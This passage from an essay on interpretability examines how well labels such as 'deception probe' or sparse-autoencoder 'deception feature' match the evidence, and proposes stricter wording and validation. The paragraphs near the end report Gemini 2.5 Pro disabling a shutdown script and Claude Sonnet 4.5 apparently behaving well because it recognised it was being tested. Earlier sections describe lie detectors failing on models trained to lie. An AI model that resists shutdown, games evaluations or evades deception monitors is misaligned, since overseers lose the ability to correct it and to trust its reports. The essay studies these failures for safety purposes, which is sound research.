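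The researchers scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies, where chance is 0.5. On requested lies told by the original Qwen models, the three detectors that don't use the reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the "Did you lie?" probe fell to 0.65 and the other two to 0.52 and 0.50. When the researchers used a prompt instead of training to produce the hidden belief about gender, the "Did you lie?" probe still worked well and the other two still failed. So the training itself seems to have reduced what the "Did you lie?" probe could detect, while the other two detectors failed on this kind of lie even without the training.

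The detector that reads the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the written reasoning to confirm the models' beliefs, and so kept only models whose lies were visible there. They acknowledge that this problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection.

### What the label may say

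None of these probes has earned the label "deception probe" in Smith and colleagues' sense. That would require evidence that the score follows an aim of misleading someone when truth, instructions and subject matter stay the same. Narrower labels fit better:

| Probe | A label that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Instruction pair | "Tends to score higher on replies in settings that call for deception" |
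| "Did you lie?" | "Detects many lies that a prompt asks for" |
| Truth probe trained on statements | "Detects many false statements and some misleading ones" |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | "Detects statements that contradict the model's default answers, including in role-play" |

The last of these is a considerable achievement, because the probe learnt from simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, yet it still separates true from false replies when a model speaks as a phrenologist. It may be more useful for protecting users from misinformation than a probe for deceptive aims, because it also detects falsehoods that the model states without intending to deceive. Unless someone tests it on misleading truths, there is no evidence that it can detect answers like Mr Bronston's.

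How much the difference between these labels matters depends on how the probe is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, as one tool among several, from a strong hope that they could support confident claims about what a model believes. An auditor who uses a probe to choose which transcripts to read first can tolerate some false alarms caused by sarcasm, since reading the transcript will usually correct them. A low score, however, is weak evidence that a model is honest, because two of the detectors performed at or barely above chance on models that had learnt to lie in training.

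## Labels on sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations, so researchers can train one without first deciding which replies are deceptive, as they had to for the deception probes. People name the directions afterwards, and one that is active mainly on passages about liars becomes the "deception" feature. They have to decide what counts as deception only when they test the name.

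### How features arise and get their names

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the two steps and the loss that training minimises as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z).$$

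Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is how active that feature is. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. In the original design, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and the second term is the sum of the entries of $z$, so a larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer features active. A newer design called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiments, $k$ was 64 and the dictionary (the full set of features) had 16,384 entries.

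The SAE's training loss has no term for whether a feature means anything to a person or whether the model uses it. Researchers have found empirically that many features can be named. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), for example, crowdworkers rated SAE features as much more interpretable than single neurons.

Features are named based on the passages that activate them most, and dictionaries are so large that a language model usually writes the descriptions. *Detection scoring* then grades each description by having a language model use it to guess which passages in a mixed set activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

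### Testing a name on passages that did not suggest it

Suppose a character tells a lie in each of the twenty passages that most activate a feature, and the feature is labeled "deception" on that basis. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on SAE features calls the label's fit with those passages circular evidence, because the label was derived from them. Other labels, such as "secrecy", "betrayal" and "dialogue in crime novels", might fit the same passages just as well.

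Twenty passages are also a tiny and unusual sample. The features that reappeared most reliably in Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, or 44,000 times in ten million tokens. The twenty strongest activations are fewer than one in 2,000 of these, and the weaker ones may occur in passages about a different subject.

Using new passages removes the circularity, but the test is still easy if the passages that don't fit the label are random text. For example, a feature for secrecy of any kind might be labelled "deception". If it is active on 90% of new passages about deception, since most of them involve a secret, and on 1% of random passages, the label predicts its activity with about 94% accuracy in a balanced test. If it is also active on 80% of passages in which someone openly refuses to reveal something, accuracy falls to 55% when those passages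 replace the random text.

A fair test therefore needs near misses, which are passages that resemble the concept without belonging to it, as well as cases of the concept that lack its usual vocabulary. For a feature that supposedly responds to text about deception, they might include these:

| Passage | Prediction | Rival name if the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| A seller winds back a car's mileage counter, and no word like "lie" appears. | Active | "Words for lying" |
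| A witness gets a date wrong in good faith. | Inactive | "False statements" |
| A doctor openly declines to discuss a patient. | Inactive | "Secrecy" |
| A reviewer sarcastically praises a terrible hotel. | Inactive | "Saying the opposite of what one thinks" |
| A burglar in a crime novel breaks a window. | Inactive | "Crime fiction" |

The researcher should write the test passages before seeing how active the feature is on them, and should also sample text from the feature's full range of activity to see what else activates it. If the label means that the model itself is deceiving someone, the test should use the model's own honest and deceptive replies, not stories about liars. *Case Study* notes that researchers rarely run such discriminant tests on SAE features.

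### Dictionaries from different seeds

A label can pass such a test even if another training run would not have produced the direction it names. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

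Only 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had excellent descriptions. "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" scored 0.865 in one dictionary, but the feature paired with it in the other had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and an unrelated description. Features that appear in more of the dictionaries tend to have higher detection scores, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear.

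Later work makes the picture less bleak. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature had a close match, again with a cosine of at least 0.7, in the other runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. That isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the model and dictionary size differ and only the decoder directions had to match. The type of SAE also matters:

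| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of runs | Features found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Deleting the features that seldom reappear also did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than deleting stable ones. This held even when the researchers deleted four times as many of them to compensate for their activating less often. Their descriptions tend to concern spelling and punctuation, and 38.9% mention a substring, compared with 11.3% for stable features. An abstract feature like "deception" is therefore more likely than most to be stable, but it is still worth checking its stability before relying on it.

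More training makes features more consistent between seeds, up to a point. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that the overlap between seeds rose with training, so an overlap figure partly measures the training budget. With a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9, the overlap reached only about 20% after 200 million activations. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK runs, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion tokens.

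The remaining instability may come from the choice of axes. Two perpendicular axes can describe any point in a plane, and they work equally well when rotated by 45 degrees. If activations related to dishonesty fill a plane, one run might divide it into "lying" and "concealing" and another into "deceiving a friend" and "deceiving an official". Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same subspace. They also generated artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. If this happens in a real model, the label would describe the plane rather than any single direction in it. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

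Low agreement between seeds limits how valid a label can be, as low reliability does for any measure. A label can still be wrong when agreement is high. For example, if ninety-six dictionaries all contained the same secrecy feature, a careless reader could mislabel it "deception" in every one.

### Features in networks that have learnt nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately left out the correction for testing thousands of locations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness. If someone tests 16,384 SAE features for an association with deception at the 1% significance level without this correction, about 164 will pass even if none is related to deception.

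Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which had learnt nothing from text. In many settings, the feature descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models, and reconstruction was similar too. This can happen because a random network still receives a different vector for each token, so a feature can be active on one particular word, and a short description will predict its activity well. A feature for deception that covers many different wordings would be much more surprising in a random network.

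Other measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, compared trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAEs were only slightly better on automated descriptions but much better on most tests that used known concepts. Agreement between seeds also distinguishes the two kinds of model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features nearly vanished in a random GPT-2, although feature descriptions could still score highly.

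*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses two other controls. One shuffles the descriptions among the features to show how well a description scores on a feature it wasn't written for. The other keeps the trained model but replaces the learned dictionary with random directions. Changing a random direction had no explainable effect on the output, even in late layers, where the effects of SAE features were easiest to explain. This suggests that the learned directions capture something random ones don't, at least in late layers.

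### Features that split or absorb one another

Even in a trained model, the sparsity penalty can divide a concept so that its label becomes misleading. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one broad feature may *split* into several narrow ones, so "deception" might become "perjury", "phishing" and "cheating at cards". Each narrow label may be accurate, but none of these features represents deception as a whole.

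*Absorption* is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which a feature for words starting with L can be inactive on "lion" because a feature for that word activates instead.

The sparsity penalty can stop a general deception feature from activating on phishing emails. Suppose the activation on a phishing email is $u + v$, where $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors, $u$ represents deception in general, and $v$ represents what is particular to phishing. Two separate features would each have an activity of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature along $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ would reconstruct the same activation with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower.

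A monitor that watched only the general feature would miss these emails, and the feature's top passages wouldn't show the gap. Testing the label on a list of well-known kinds of deception would reveal it. Absorption probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement between seeds, though. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of absorption in their dictionaries, but the available measure suits the residual stream better than the MLP outputs they studied.

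### Do features isolate known concepts?

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so it is hard to tell how well an SAE has separated them. Mueller and colleagues addressed this by using their generated sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and topic. They trained several types of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B activations from about 382,000 of these sentences, and compared these SAEs with published ones trained on ordinary text.

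Most features predicted only one concept, as a valid label requires. But most concepts were spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten features before its accuracy stopped improving. The single best feature for a concept also tracked it much less closely than a probe did, unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. Someone who already knows they are looking for deception and has labelled examples would therefore do better with a probe.

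Next came steering. For each value of a concept, such as past tense, they took the feature that correlated with it best and set it to five times its highest normal activity. A probe at the last layer measured how much the log-odds of every value changed. Writing $\Delta_{ij}$ for the change in value $j$ when they steered the feature for value $i$, the selectivity of that feature is

$$\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_{ij}|},$$

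where the sum covers all values of the *other* concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and how strongly the concepts were correlated. The side effects together were thus larger than the intended effect. These figures sound worse than they are, because the sum has seven to nine terms. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the typical side effect was about half the size of the intended effect, and 0.84 means about 15%. Still, a feature that predicted only the tense of a sentence could also change its sentiment when the researchers pushed on it.

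The side effects arose because each feature affected several concepts by itself, not because the features interfered with each other. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). Showing that two features don't interact is therefore not enough to show that each affects only one concept.

The experiment used four concepts in simple sentences, which are much easier for SAEs to separate than deception, sarcasm and role-play in real conversations. But it also steered at five times the highest normal activity, far outside what the model usually processes, and weaker steering might have had fewer side effects.

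### What steering says about a name

If a researcher amplifies the "deception" feature and the model starts to lie, this supports the label better than more matching passages would, because the label wasn't based on the model's behavior under steering. But amplifying a feature for "villains in fiction" or "give the wrong answer" could also make a model lie. To distinguish these possibilities, the researcher would need to check whether the steered model also becomes sarcastic, adopts a character or makes pointless arithmetic mistakes, and whether it misleads people without saying anything false.

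A label may also describe a feature's input correctly but its output incorrectly. Mueller and colleagues cite a finding by Arad and colleagues (2025) that the features that best detect a concept in a text are almost entirely different from those that best control it in the output. A feature that is active when the model reads about a fraud may do nothing to make the model commit one. "Text about deception" may still be a good label for that feature even if steering with it fails. Successful steering with some other feature supports a label for that feature's effect, but not for what activates it.

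The effect of steering also depends on how strongly the feature is activated. According to *Case Study*, setting the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to its usual activity changes the text only subtly. At five times that level the model writes about the bridge, and at ten times or more it becomes incoherent. The middle range makes the best demonstration, but it is weak evidence of what the feature does at ordinary levels. A more informative test of a deception label would be to switch the feature off in cases where the model does deceive someone, and compare the result with switching off another equally active feature.

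### The return to single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Marks and colleagues needed only about 100 features to explain most of how Pythia-70M matches verbs to subjects, but around 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. However, they counted any coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, including those of the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons inside MLP blocks describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do.

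In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are mostly understandable as they are. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, while about 7% have two related functions and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In one example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the final result might think the neuron had unrelated functions.

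Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on the auditor's judgement about how weak an activation to count and what to regard as one thing. An essay can reasonably leave these choices open, but the figure then can't be compared directly with a score for SAE features.

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions more formally on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description, which a second model used to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, so a "deception" label on a secrecy neuron could do about as well. In another test, which was harder to pass by accident, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description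 alone. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.

They also zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. This result qualifies the claim that a model's computation can be described briefly in terms of neurons, but it doesn't test whether each neuron has one function.

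In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied which concepts individual neurons contribute to a model's output. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. They identified the concepts this vector contributes, and checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

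Cammarata's audits test whether a neuron's activity has one main explanation, while Shone and Dunlap test whether its contribution has one subject. The answers can differ greatly for the same neuron. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix religion with computer security, although its output has a single function. The automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

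That neuron also shows that having a single function doesn't guarantee a correct label. A neuron can do one thing and be labelled as doing another, while a neuron with two functions can have an accurate label that lists both. Neurons remove one doubt about SAE features, since they are part of the model and don't change with the seed of a second network. The other doubts about labels remain. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen partly by their top passages generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than trained classifiers. This is useful for a monitor that needs no labelled examples, but keyword search is a weak baseline. To justify the label "deception neuron", a neuron would still have to stay inactive on text about a doctor keeping a patient's secret, which involves secrecy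 but not deception.

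## Matching the wording of a label to the evidence, and how much validation is needed

A neuron that activates on secrets, whether deceptive or not, can still have an accurate label, such as "activates on text about secrets". Several groups have proposed rules that would encourage authors to use accurate wording, or at least let readers see when a label goes beyond its evidence.

### Stating what has to be true

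Economists who make causal claims normally state the assumptions those claims depend on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. A causal claim based on activation patching, for example, depends on the assumption that the inserted activation doesn't open a route through the network that is normally unused. If it does, the output may change a lot even though the patched component plays no part in how the model normally produces its output. Lin and Liu object to papers that cite a large patching effect as support for a causal claim without saying what else has to be true.

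One person coded ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction (matching a network's internal states to the steps of a simpler model). None had a section on these *identification assumptions*, though six discussed them in part. Five used a score in place of the assumptions, and three partly did. The other two, which kept the score and the assumptions separate, were studies of how the methods fail. Two people then coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They also found no dedicated section, and 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of the assumptions, depending on the rule for settling disagreements.

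The zero out of 30 is weak evidence, because an abstract doesn't show which sections a paper has. The ten papers are better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose them by hand and don't treat them as representative. The two coders agreed only weakly about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule would have the same effect.

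The proposed remedy is a protocol for papers that make causal claims. Researchers would state in the abstract that the claim is causal and what strategy supports it, then list their assumptions in a numbered section. For each assumption, they would give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or at least a finding that would count against it.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues placed both the method and the wording of each claim on Pearl's causal hierarchy. In about half the cases, the wording could be read as claiming more than the method supports. This figure depends heavily on how verbs are interpreted. They treat "encodes" as possibly implying a counterfactual claim, but many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read the property. Joshi and colleagues accept this, and regard the result as a sign of unsettled terminology rather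 than unreliable findings.

Counterfactual claims, at the top of the hierarchy, are also easier to test for networks than for people, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a head switched off. Anyone making such a claim still has to specify what replaces the head's output and what else stays fixed.

### Grading the evidence as a whole

Mechanistic Validity, a website from May 2026 that names no authors, sets out a broader framework for claims that a component implements some computation. It divides the evidence into five types:

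| Type of validity | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Construct | Whether the claim is falsifiable and specific to a task, and whether different methods agree |
| Internal | Whether the component is needed, enough and specific, and whether the result is consistent |
| External | Whether the effect is large, and holds for other prompts and models |
| Measurement | Whether the scores are reliable and clearly better than a baseline |
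| Interpretive | Whether the description fits the kind of evidence and excludes alternatives |

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* turns this evidence into five grades:

1. **Proposed.** The claim is precise enough to be wrong, and someone has measured something relevant to it.
2. **Causally suggestive.** Removing the component does more damage than removing a random set of the same size.
3. **Mechanistically supported.** The component is also enough to produce the behaviour and specific to it, and the result holds up across prompts, ablation methods or seeds.
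4. **Triangulated.** Methods with different weaknesses agree, and at least two of three or more independent predictions have succeeded.
5. **Validated (within scope).** Researchers know what every part does, and a new quantitative prediction has come true.

Two other verdicts, "underdetermined" (the evidence fits several mechanisms equally well) and "disconfirmed", are outside this order. The weakest type of evidence limits the grade, so excellent ablations can't make up for an unreliable score. The site places most published circuits in the second grade. Its strongest candidate for the fourth grade is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. One of its examples of the fifth is a tiny network trained only on modular addition.

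The site chose its own numerical thresholds, such as two successful predictions out of three. The order of the grades is also debatable. Llama's math heads can't do mathematics when most other heads are off, so they would stay in the second grade no matter how specific they were or how many methods found them. Requiring a component to be sufficient on its own makes sense for a whole circuit but not for one part of a longer process.

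In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) mainly propose a shared platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms, and where guidelines would develop from recurring problems. They don't think the field is ready for a fixed checklist, but they give examples of what auditors might look for, such as whether researchers ran their method on scrambled labels and reported results on random slices of the data. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods had made them impossible to compare.

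### What the rules would catch

Under Lin and Liu's protocol, the discoverers of the "hazardous-knowledge head" would have had to state that a WMDP score reflects hazardous knowledge and name a finding that would count against this. An equal fall on MMLU is an obvious candidate. Mechanistic Validity's specificity requirement would also expose the mistake, provided that the comparison tasks included MMLU. The causal hierarchy would not expose it, because the WMDP score does depend on the head.

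A deception probe that tracks obedience is harder to catch. If researchers say only that the probe detects deception, they make no causal claim, so Lin and Liu's protocol doesn't apply. "Deception is decodable here" is the weakest kind of claim on the causal hierarchy, but it is still false if the probe tracks obedience. Both proposals regulate the verb in a claim, such as "encodes" or "causes", but the mistake in these probes is the noun "deception". Mechanistic Validity does ask researchers to rule out alternatives, but its criteria are mostly about circuits and give little guidance on choosing the nuisance variables for a probe.

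Under all three proposals, the phrase "*the* circuit" would be open to question when several circuits can do the same task. None would reveal that a high overlap between two models' heads came from the code's rule for breaking ties. Mechanistic Validity counts overlap between circuits as evidence of convergence, so an inflated figure could have raised the grade. Only someone who reruns the analysis is likely to find an error like that, as Cooney and colleagues did with the code for the instruction-pair probe. Lan and colleagues' platform would at least attach such corrections to the original claim, so people who use the probe would see them.

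### A scale of wording

The following scale applies to the verb and the noun together. Each wording should also name the model and the data.

| Wording | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| "Activates on X, in these texts" | Passages from the component's full range of activity contain X, and near misses seldom activate it. |
| "Predicts X, on this data" | It scores well on new examples, including when the likeliest nuisances are held fixed. |
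| "Affects Y, on these prompts" | Changing it moves the output Y more than changing matched controls does. |
| "Is needed for X, on these tasks" | Removing it causes a large drop, clearly larger than for matched control sets. The label names the replacement value unless a second one gives the same result. |
| "Is needed for X more than for Z" | The same removal largely spares Z, which is as hard as X and includes X's nearest neighbours. |
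| "Does F", where F is a step such as copying a number | F and its closest rival predict different results in some experiment, and F's prediction comes true. A method with different weaknesses agrees. |
| "Is the seat of X" | The component is needed for X more than for other capabilities, on varied tasks that together represent X, and the step it does belongs to X. |

Evidence for a wording low in the table doesn't always support the wordings above it. For example, head L16H21 seems to copy the first number of a sum, but nobody has tested whether the model relies on it more for sums than for other tasks with numbers.

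On this scale, "hazardous-knowledge head" becomes "head needed for WMDP and MMLU, as standard software scores them, in Llama-3.2-3B with the head's output set to zero". The new label doesn't mention knowledge because zeroing the head hardly changed the score on ARC Challenge, which also requires knowledge.

In the second example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted an "evaluation-awareness" direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This result supports the label "direction whose subtraction raised misaligned behaviour from 0% to about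 8% on these tests". But the rate could also have risen because the subtraction made the model less careful in general. To justify the name "evaluation-awareness", researchers would need to show that subtracting random directions of equal length has less effect, and that subtracting this direction changes little when the model doesn't think it is being tested.

### When a useful tool might be enough

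The longer label is clumsy, and Anthropic's researchers learned something important without it: a score of 0% was not a safe basis for trusting the model. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for judging interpretability by results like this. They recommend using *proxy tasks*, which are measurable and stand in for the real goal, and using the simplest method that succeeds at them.

Their best argument comes from their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They learned little about whether the features were useful from improving the reconstruction of activations, and much more from proxy tasks. They had expected classifiers built on a few interpretable features to cope better with new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. A researcher who had spent that year refining the features' labels might never have discovered this.

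Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without labeling any of its components. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

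Urgency strengthens the case for using internal monitors with imperfect labels. Lindsey (2026) announced in December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining models and now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. An imperfectly labelled monitor may be well worth having if the alternative is no internal monitor at all.

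A tool can also be useful when its training doesn't ensure that its labels are true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The descriptions still helped auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 find cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed these cases with independent methods. When people use descriptions as leads to check, a wrong one wastes some time but needn't mislead them.

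### When the label matters

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations under which the method would pass that task but fail at the real goal. For example, a truth probe that actually tracks obedience fails once the model is told to lie, and in deployment there are usually no known correct answers to reveal the failure. Such failures can be large, as when detectors fell almost to chance on models trained to lie. Nanda and colleagues accept the danger. They give the example of a lie detector that would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception because it catches only explicit admissions.

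The Sonnet 4.5 result has the same problem if people want to draw a stronger conclusion from it. The change in the rate was enough to show that 0% was fragile, but concluding that the model had been hiding misaligned behaviour is justified only if the direction represents evaluation awareness rather than general carefulness. Lindsey's update raises a similar question because the team also investigates what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved, and an answer that relies on a labelled component can be no more trustworthy than the label.

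*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that pragmatic tools only postpone the work of understanding a model. A deception probe is easy to build, but labelling the examples to test it may require knowing what the model is thinking. Researchers could instead train a model to deceive, but they would then have to show that it behaves as intended for the right reasons, and find out how the probe scores harmless models trained in similar ways. The essay does consider probes reasonable for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training.

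How much validation a label needs depends largely on whether anyone would find out that it was wrong. People can judge a jailbreak from the text, so a team that reads a sample of conversations will notice when its jailbreak probe starts to fail, and can retrain it without knowing exactly what it measures. Nobody can check for hidden deception that way, so a deception label has to rely much more on evidence that the probe measures deception.

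An experiment could test how much discriminant evidence is worth. Researchers would take probes that do equally well on a proxy task, some of which pass discriminant tests and some of which fail. They would fix the probes and their thresholds, then try them on a new model, on the original model after further training, and on kinds of deception not used to select the probes. If performance fell equally in both groups, the pragmatic side would be right that discriminant tests aren't worth the effort. If it fell much more for the probes that failed those tests, that would show that checking construct validity has practical value.

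The researchers should predict the failures beforehand. Joshi and colleagues attribute the disappointing performance of sparse-autoencoder classifiers to training data that didn't determine which features should carry over to new data. That may be right, but it could explain almost any failure after the fact. They also say their theory makes such failures predictable, and the experiment could test this.

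Existing results partly support each side. Klein's equally accurate probes differed widely in how much they depended on a nuisance variable, so accuracy alone is a poor way to choose between them. But passing a few discriminant tests doesn't guarantee that a probe is valid. On one Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' small tests but failed on role-play.

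The two sides also partly agree. Nanda and colleagues accept, as a proxy task, deriving a falsifiable prediction from a hypothesis about the model and testing it. Cronbach and Meehl asked psychologists for much the same thing, but they wanted many varied predictions and a statement of how the predictions fit together.

### The cost of full validation

Suppose a researcher tests one set of heads on ten tasks, with 100 random control sets and two replacement values. Each task takes one run of the intact model and 101 runs for each replacement value, for a total of 203. The ten tasks take 2,030 runs, about twenty times as many as Bair and colleagues needed to find their math heads. For a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, removing each feature once per task and replacement value would take 327,680 runs, not counting controls.

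Barez and colleagues propose an even broader evaluation, which also covers how much of a behaviour the components explain and whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model. They warn that the full evaluation takes a lot of resources, perhaps too many for large studies. They also warn that the human experiments are slow and subjective, and that the success thresholds may have little theoretical basis.

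Good test material can be harder to get than computing time. More than half of the rewritten restaurant reviews in Klein's study failed the checks. Equivalent edits for deception would be harder to write and much harder to check. Some of the validation also has to be repeated for each new model, since a label that held for the old model may not hold for the new one.

Few labels need full validation, though. Someone who uses a feature to decide which transcripts to read first can accept the wording "activates on", but someone who deletes a head and claims that a dangerous ability is gone needs evidence that the ability depended on that head and that nothing else in the model can take over. Researchers can also save money by starting with the comparison most likely to prove the label wrong. For the hazardous-knowledge head, that meant running MMLU with and without the head.
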